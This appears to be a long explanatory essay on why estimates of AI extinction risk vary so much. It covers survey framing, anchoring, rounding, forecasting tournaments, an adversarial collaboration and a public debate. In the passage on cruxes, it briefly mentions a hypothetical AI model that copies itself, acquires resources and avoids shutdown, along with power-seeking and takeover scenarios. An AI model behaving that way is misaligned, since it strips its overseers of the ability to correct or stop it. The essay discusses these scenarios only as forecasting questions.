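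Grace and colleagues asked respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and varied the format of the question. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would apply. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. The group that received probabilities reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the group that received periods reached it after 34, although someone with a settled view should give the same timeline in either format.

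Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Other experiments on forecasting suggest that fixing the probabilities gives more reliable answers than fixing the quantities. More reliable answers help researchers pick out good forecasters, but the answers can still be too early or too late.

An even larger gap appeared between answers about tasks and answers about occupations. Researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The questions also differed in more than this wording. The one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever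 the cause, a gap of more than sixty years appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the respondents were specialists answering questions about their own field.

### Anchors

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the shift in the public survey to anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. The classic demonstration is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, and it always stopped at 10 or 65. Participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65.

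Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust in the direction that seems right and stop too soon. If they stop at the first value they find plausible, an anchor has more effect when the plausible range is wider. The wheel changed estimates by a factor of less than two, but the answers had to lie between 0 and 100 and most people know roughly how many countries Africa has. As titotal points out, the probability of extinction has no such natural limits. A respondent who finds everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion plausible may answer 1 in 100 if she starts from ordinary percentages, and close to 1 in a billion if she starts from lightning strikes.

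On this account, the percentage format is also an anchor. Titotal observes that the percentages people meet in everyday life are almost always above 1%, whereas "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind, so people's idea of a small number depends on the format. People also tend to judge "1 in 50" a larger chance than "20 in 1,000", although both equal 2%. If 1-in-X chances feel large, someone expressing a faint worry in that format has to choose a bigger X. That would lower the estimates, which is the direction the survey found, though probably not by much.

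Anchoring alone doesn't show which answer is worse, because the examples may have either misled the graduates or taught them how small a probability can be.

### Answers that stand for "I don't know"

Some people who give a probability of 50% mean that they have no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued this in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), after surveys had found far more answers of exactly 50 than of nearby numbers. They attributed the excess to people using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. The excess shrank when respondents marked their answer on a visible scale from 0 to 100% instead of coming up with a number themselves.

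The same habit affects people who read probabilities. Mandel and Irwin (2023) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. Participants who received numbers, alone or with words, were less prone to the "fifty-fifty blip" and better at telling low probabilities from high ones.

A few such answers can raise the mean substantially. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents put the risk of extinction at 1% and the other ten answer 50% because they have no idea. The mean is then 5.9%, while the median is still 1%. In the AI Impacts surveys, the mean is well above the median. Answers of this kind could account for part of the gap, but so could researchers who expect a catastrophe.

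Rounding affects many more answers. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari inferred how coarsely each person rounds from their answers to many questions in a large American survey of older adults. A "50" from someone who answers only 0, 50 or 100 could stand for anything from 25 to 75, while a "50" from someone who also gives answers like 43 or 2 probably means something close to 50. They therefore treat each answer as a range whose width depends on the respondent's rounding habits.

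If a respondent rounds to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold range. Rounding distorts estimates more near zero. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is about 1 in 10,000 but uses only whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which suggests that extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times their actual estimate. People who are reluctant to call anything impossible will choose 1%, so rounding will consistently overstate their estimates.

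Small differences between probability estimates can be informative when forecasters have practice. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes a study of forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The forecasters' own numbers were more accurate than the same numbers rounded to match verbal categories such as "very unlikely", which American intelligence analysts use for 5 to 20%. But those forecasts were about geopolitical questions that resolved quickly enough to give the forecasters feedback.

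### The pull towards the middle

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), offer a more general account that covers people who have some idea of the answer but don't trust it. They gave participants problems about gambles, about updating beliefs on evidence and about the economy, and asked how certain they were of each answer. Participants who were less certain gave answers closer to the middle of the scale. In simplified form, the model is

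stated probability = *w* × private estimate + (1 − *w*) × default

where the default is the answer a person would give before thinking about the problem, and the weight *w* falls as they become less sure of their own reasoning. For a question with two possible outcomes the default is often 50%. When Enke and Graeber redescribed a problem so that it had ten possible outcomes instead of two, the answers moved down, as they should if the default is an equal share for each outcome.

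A slight pull towards 50% is enough to hide very large differences in belief. The table uses a weight of 0.9, picked for illustration.

| Private estimate | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 in a million | 5.0% |

Three respondents who privately estimated the risk at 0.1%, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million would all say "about 5%". Their agreement would come from the default of 50% and would be almost no evidence about extinction. If a list of rare events lowered that default to something like 1 in 10 million, the same people might give answers far below 5% without changing their minds about any danger.

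Nobody has shown that this happened in the public survey, but the model fits experiments in which the true probability is known. In those experiments, people generally overstate low probabilities and understate high ones. The model also predicts that less confident respondents will give higher estimates of rare events. A survey could test this by asking respondents how confident they are in their estimates.

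### Splitting an event into causes

People usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge its causes separately than when they judge the event as a whole. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler documented this in *Support Theory* (1994) by asking Stanford students about causes of death. The students put the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes as a whole was 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

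Tversky and Koehler's theory is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. Naming the parts of A brings to mind possibilities that the general description left out, so the parts together have at least as much support as the whole. The true shares at the time were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural. Splitting the categories therefore brought the first estimate closer to the truth and took the second further away.

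Support theory predicts that separate estimates of extinction from AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids will add up to more than the answer to a single question about extinction. It may explain why AI Impacts' wording about losing control of AI drew a higher median than its wording about AI in general. It also fits the lower figure for extremely bad outcomes when researchers had to divide 100% among several possibilities, since listing the good outcomes in the question gives them more support.

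More detail can also lower an estimate. In a series of experiments, participants who learned the small probabilities of the separate pathways to an outcome judged the outcome less likely, even though they had also seen the correct total. Later work suggests that this is partly due to a minority of people who have trouble with probabilities. The results may differ from Tversky and Koehler's because their students had to imagine the causes, while these participants mostly saw a list of small numbers.

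Splitting an event into steps that must all happen can also make an estimate too low. Titotal recalls that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and assumed a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%. He later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. Titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the rest. An estimate of extinction risk can therefore go up or down depending on whether the questioner divides the event into alternative causes or successive steps.

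### Why ignorance doesn't justify 5%

A respondent may give 5% deliberately, because a lower number seems arrogant. In titotal's example, a man called Ed estimates the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure there will be no eruption, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

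Ed's rule is that any event he knows little about must have a probability of at least 5%. Most things that could happen in a given period don't, so someone with no special knowledge of an event should start with a low probability. For example, Mellers and colleagues put the annual risk of dying in an earthquake in the United States at 1 in 9 million. A newcomer to seismology who followed Ed's rule would overstate that risk at least 450,000-fold.

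The rule also leads to contradictions. Suppose Ed hears about 21 ways humanity could go extinct this century and knows little about any of them. The rule gives each a probability of 5%, for a total of 105%, but only one of them can cause the extinction, so the total can't exceed 100%. If he then learned that one of the 21 was really two separate dangers, the rule would double the probability he gave it.

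Accusations of overconfidence can push people towards the same error. Titotal discusses an essay which argued that it "seems overly confident" to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. He replies that very few people want to kill billions of others, that the project would need dozens or hundreds of conspirators, and that hitting a planet is harder than missing it. These facts all support a very low estimate, and someone can know them without being an expert on asteroids.

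An estimate of 5% for AI or for extinction as a whole could still be right. A person may have specific reasons to think that a danger is unlike the thousands of rare events that never happen. Those reasons then have to justify the size of the estimate, because ignorance alone would justify 5% for Yellowstone just as well.

### Whether experts are less easily moved

The follow-up format would probably have had less effect on the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Many of the experts had thought about extinction before anyone asked them for a number, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than most graduates. Both groups also performed better than the educated public on questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

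A smaller effect could still be large. If the new format had lowered the superforecasters' 1% estimate by a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, the estimate would have become 1 in 100,000. As of September 2024 the institute had not tried the format on experts or superforecasters, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. He added that there was very little research on whether anyone forecasts accurately when probabilities are low. Practice on ordinary questions may not help much, because a forecaster who works in steps of one percentage point never has to tell 0.004% from 0.008%. Expertise also did not keep the AI researchers' forecasts from doubling from 17 to 34 years with the format.

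The tournament's background material on AI also gave participants an anchor. It listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. The others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The experts' final median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, not far from 5%. One participant who put the risk at 22% suspected that others had treated the highest published estimates as the upper limit of a sensible answer.

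This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it first appears, because superforecasters had the same material and ended at 0.38%. The earlier forecasts were also relevant information, unlike a number on a wheel, so moving towards them could be a reasonable response. But if those forecasts had copied an earlier number, participants would have been counting one opinion several times. Titotal imagines a prominent thinker who makes up a figure of 5% for a new danger, after which others defer to it until it looks like a consensus. An organiser could measure the influence of earlier forecasts by giving them to half of the participants and giving the other half only the arguments behind them.

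### Better ways of asking about small probabilities

Because researchers can't check estimates of extinction risk, they can instead test a way of asking on rare events whose frequency they know. Karger demonstrated this in the interview by asking Luisa Rodriguez, the host, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that deaths from stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of around 1 in 50,000.

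Here the example raised the estimate, so a list of rare events doesn't lower every answer. Karger acknowledged that one person's answer to one question can't show whether the method helps on average. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment to test different ways of asking for low and middling probabilities. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether that result would hold up.

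Morris, in a post written with the institute, describes two tests for skilled forecasters with good incentives. The first checks whether their judgements of tiny probabilities contradict one another, and the second checks whether their judgements are accurate in simulated worlds, where the researchers can establish the true probabilities. Morris also proposes a method from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as brightness and weight. People would say whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as a lightning strike, instead of giving a number.

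Comparisons of this kind can narrow an estimate quickly. Suppose a respondent is sure only that a risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in a billion, a range of eight powers of ten. She first says whether it is above or below 1 in 100,000. If she says below, she next compares it with 1 in 10 million. A third comparison leaves a range of one power of ten. The starting point could still act as an anchor, so researchers would need to start different people at different points. If those who began at 1 in 1,000 gave higher final estimates than those who began at 1 in 10 million, the difference would measure the anchor's effect.

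A survey can also show respondents what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics has implied that four-fifths of the biological risk is natural. If that surprises her, she can change one of the numbers. This method can reveal contradictions between answers, but not a mistake that makes all of them a thousand times too high.

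Whether forecasters can distinguish tiny probabilities also matters for policy. Morris reports that some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the second as if it were the first, which is a thousand times higher. But people rarely think about chances as small as one in a hundred million, so they may often say 0.001% when they mean something far smaller and seldom do the reverse. In that case, many low estimates would already be too high.

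A way of asking that works for lightning and bee stings may not work for extinction, because those events have yearly statistics and extinction has none. Karger proposes working up to extinction through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Forecasters can still use data on past deaths to answer that question, but they also have to guess how technology will change the risk.

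## Tournament and debate evidence on how people revise

Debate is another way to correct an estimate. If two groups give different probabilities because each knows things the other doesn't, their estimates should move closer together once they share what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to see whether experts and superforecasters would persuade each other.

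### Four months of discussion

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Everyone began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams before the organisers mixed the two groups. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more.

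The organisers couldn't score forecasts about 2100 against events. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that for all dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting the answers of the experts and the superforecasters. They also gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast well. Participants therefore had a reason to understand and persuade the other side, but they weren't rewarded for agreeing with it.

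The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the final median estimates for all causes combined, and Hadshar gives those for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
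| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

Much of the disagreement about AI was about timing. The experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts answered a further survey on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by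 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' median was a little over twice the superforecasters', compared with about nine times for 2100 without the assumption. The survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, but this would probably have affected both groups.

At the start, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of an imaginary $50 billion for preventing catastrophes. By the end, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war, while the experts still gave the most to AI.

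Some experts also dropped out before the end. A commenter on the institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The final medians describe only the people who stayed. If those with the least settled views were the most likely to leave, the experts' views would look firmer than they were at the start.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

Critics of the tournament objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and could not absorb them in a few months of commenting on dozens of other questions as well. The institute responded in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to establish why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited eleven sceptics and eleven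 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. The sceptics first read a series of essays setting out the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and look for evidence that would change their minds, usually with a moderator present.

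The outcome was an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

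The gap between the groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. Nearly all of the change in percentage points came from the concerned group, whose members mostly didn't credit the debate. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were beginning to take AI risk seriously. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive. The sixth gave no reason.

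The groups' disagreement didn't mainly come from how catastrophe was defined. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among sceptics and 32% among the concerned group. Sceptics evidently found mass death likelier than extinction.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Both said that the sceptics' case rests on how many steps extinction would take, how hard it is to kill everyone and how little evidence there is beyond theory. People can list arguments without understanding them deeply, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But since the lists matched so well, more explanation alone probably wouldn't have closed the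 200-fold gap.

### What the two sides expected to learn by 2030

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. A good crux must be informative and reasonably likely to come out either way, since an event that would transform someone's view is of little use if she is nearly sure it won't happen. The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, including how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened, and spent about an hour on each of the four most promising.

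One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the expected gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The expected narrowing is so small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they gave it a probability of about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If a sceptic's estimates are consistent, her current 0.1% has to be the average of what she would believe in the two cases:

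0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% = 0.1%

If METR finds nothing, her estimate falls only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.091%. She can't think a tenfold increase is likely and be consistent with her current estimate. An event that would raise her estimate to 1% can have at most a 10% chance of happening, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The absence of such a finding would be more informative for the concerned group, whose members would worry less if several more years of progress produced no model with these abilities. But most of their highest-ranked cruxes were about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while most of the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that settled one group's main uncertainty could therefore leave the other group's views unchanged. Near-term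 economic effects, which come up often in public debate, were weak cruxes for both.

Rosenberg and colleagues compare the cruxes with an imaginary oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was worth at least 5 to 10% as much as the oracle. To illustrate the scale, they describe a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. Her risk estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These are substantial changes for one question to produce, so the cruxes may have been informative but weak at bringing the groups together.

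The 5% figure is for a single crux, and answers to several could narrow the gap further. The researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to combinations, and the cruxes probably overlap, because AI is more likely to write and run other AI systems in a world where it also evades shutdown. The two sides may also interpret the same event differently. A sceptic who hears that an AI "resisted being shut down" may assume it met the definition on a technicality, while a concerned participant may picture a system defying a government.

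Participants agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

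That question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so the answers don't show that the two groups disagreed only about dates. At a constant rate of risk, the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years would imply about 2.7% by 2100. Their median for an existential catastrophe by then was less than a twentieth of that. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to take forms that humanity would survive.

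### An hour at Harvard

Views moved more in one direction at a shorter event with a very different audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on why advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

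The main question came from the AI Impacts survey, with an added instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculate that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Between the two surveys, 29 people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

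| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke their mean estimate was already three times the AI researchers' 2023 mean. The ranges also make the size of the changes uncertain, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

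No comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, so some of the changes may be the random, momentary error found in any repeated survey. Such errors should raise answers about as often as they lower them. If all six downward moves were noise, roughly six of the upward ones probably were too, and the event would account for the other 23. Most of the movement therefore looks real, although some people may have given higher answers because they felt this was expected.

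Familiarity is harder to interpret, because Kestin and Soares asked about it only after the event. People who have just heard several surprising arguments may decide that they knew little beforehand, so being persuaded could have lowered their familiarity ratings. The expert row is based on two people who changed their answers.

This audience's mean odds rose by a factor of 1.29 in an hour. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration shifted about as much over eight weeks, with their mean odds falling by a factor of 1.27.

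### Why people revised so little

Several explanations could account for the small revisions in the tournament and the collaboration. They predict differently who will revise their estimates and when, but none of the studies was designed to compare the explanations.

If people keep their estimates because they already know the arguments, newcomers should revise theirs most. The Harvard results fit this explanation well. The tournament fits it less well, since its critics complained that the superforecasters were new to the arguments about AI, yet the superforecasters hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics in the collaboration had already been through the tournament, and the organisers chose them because their estimates were still below 1%. Arguments had already failed to persuade them once, so the fact that they were not persuaded the second time is little evidence of how a sceptic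 new to the subject would respond to 80 hours of discussion.

Weak incentives could also explain the lack of agreement. One tournament participant recalled in a comment that one initial forecast about pandemics took him about 90 minutes, and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for the task. If a lack of effort were the main cause, the collaboration should have produced much more agreement, because it paid people by the hour and had them talk directly. It didn't, and even the most active participants in the tournament rarely changed their minds.

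Neither project could pay people for the accuracy of their forecasts about 2100, though, only for their time. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern alone is weak support, since anyone who thinks AI will be harmless until it greatly surpasses humans should forecast the same way. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. This is stronger evidence, because reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to predict those forecasts accurately, and a sincere theory about AI doesn't explain why they failed to.

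Participants may also have understood the other side's arguments without trusting its judgement. One sceptic complained that the concerned spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", working through theories with little bearing on reality. Yet when asked about the price of computing power, the same person invited correction. This suggests that sceptics would defer to specialists on technical facts while doubting that technical knowledge helps predict extinction. The studies didn't test this directly, because nobody asked participants how much weight they gave to the other side's opinion. Track records couldn't have settled whose judgement to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

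People who start from different assumptions can hear the same evidence and still disagree. The economist Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people can't disagree if they began with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that it is doubtful whether people in practice begin with the same probabilities. In the collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

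If such assumptions drive the disagreement, it should appear on other topics too. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This could reflect a general belief that civilisation is fragile, but it could also reflect a habit of never answering below 1%. The groups often agreed about AI in the near term but disagreed about 2100. This is better evidence for differing assumptions, because assumptions matter more when there is less evidence to go on. Differing assumptions fit more of the findings than the other explanations do, but they don't explain where the assumptions come from, or why people kept them after learning that equally thoughtful people start from different ones.

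The explanation may be partly social. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. In the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030.

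People who become more worried because their peers do could be acting out of loyalty or good sense. If everyone whose reasoning a person trusts became more worried, those peers would probably have learned something, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds, then collecting some answers in private and others in front of the group. Participants who want to fit in should change their answers more in front of the group, while those who treat their peers' opinions as evidence should change them about equally in both settings.

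### Interpreting movement and its absence

Nine of the eleven sceptics in the collaboration changed their estimates, five upward and four downward, although the median only moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. A tenth sceptic's estimate also rose, but only to correct a typing error, so it does not count as a change of mind.

Even one person's unchanged estimate is ambiguous, because she may have ignored new evidence or found that it cancelled out. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10%, then hears during a debate about a new safety method that she thinks halves the odds and a race between companies that she thinks doubles them. Her estimate stays at 10%, as it would if she had ignored both. Asking only for her final estimate can't distinguish these cases, but asking how each piece of news changed it might.

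Scholars who took part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects describe similar experiences. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some of that last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, and a change in a single probability wouldn't capture that progress.

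A person may also keep her estimate unchanged because she has already taken the arguments into account. A specialist who has heard the arguments for extinction risk many times should barely respond to hearing them again, unless they contain something new. This may have been true of the experts at Harvard, but people who had stopped listening years ago would have given the same answers.

A change in someone's estimate is no better as a sign of learning. The newcomers at Harvard became both more worried and more confident, and Kestin and Soares take the increase in confidence as additional evidence that people updated their beliefs. But a fluent speaker can raise both worry and confidence whether or not he is right. If an equally able sceptic had spoken instead, the same newcomers might have lowered their estimates by twelve points and also become more confident. Randomly assigning people to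 one speaker or the other would show how much their answers depend on the speaker, and asking them again a few months later would show how much of the change lasted.

People can also say in advance how evidence would change their estimates, as participants in the collaboration did when they gave an estimate for each way a crux might turn out. The sceptics said that one finding by METR would raise their estimate tenfold from 0.1%, even though it looked immovable during the eight weeks of debate. If METR reports that finding and they stay at 0.1%, there will be good reason to call them stubborn.

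## Track records and substitutes for them

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons, clean energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

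Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
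| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities for the four results were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the results are treated as independent, multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four. If the results are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about three to one.

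On climate technology, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

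Individual participants beat the educated public but not two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

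A forecaster who always predicts no change would give extinction a probability of zero every year and would have a perfect record until extinction happened. So a good score on questions where predicting no change is usually right is poor evidence that a forecaster can judge how likely an unprecedented change is.

### What the missing correlation shows

The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk were all close to zero, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

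The institute compared forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions with their beliefs about long-run ones, because nobody's accuracy on long-run questions is known yet. Short-run skill could therefore still carry over to long-run accuracy. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 2%, skilled forecasters all answer between 1% and 4%, and unskilled ones answer anything from 0.1% to 40%. If the unskilled are as likely to be too low as too high, skill could be nearly uncorrelated with the size of the estimate, even though the skilled are much closer to the truth. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the spread of the two groups' answers as well as how high they are.

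Noise can also hide a real correlation. A participant's score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, and her estimate of extinction contains momentary error. The correlation that researchers observe is approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of estimates)

If the true correlation was 0.3 and both measures had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.15 on average. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations almost that large. The result makes a strong link unlikely unless the measures were very noisy, but a modest link is still possible.

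More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and some will separate the two groups better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Even a clear result would be better evidence about how fast AI develops than about whether it kills people.

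### Forecasts over 25 years

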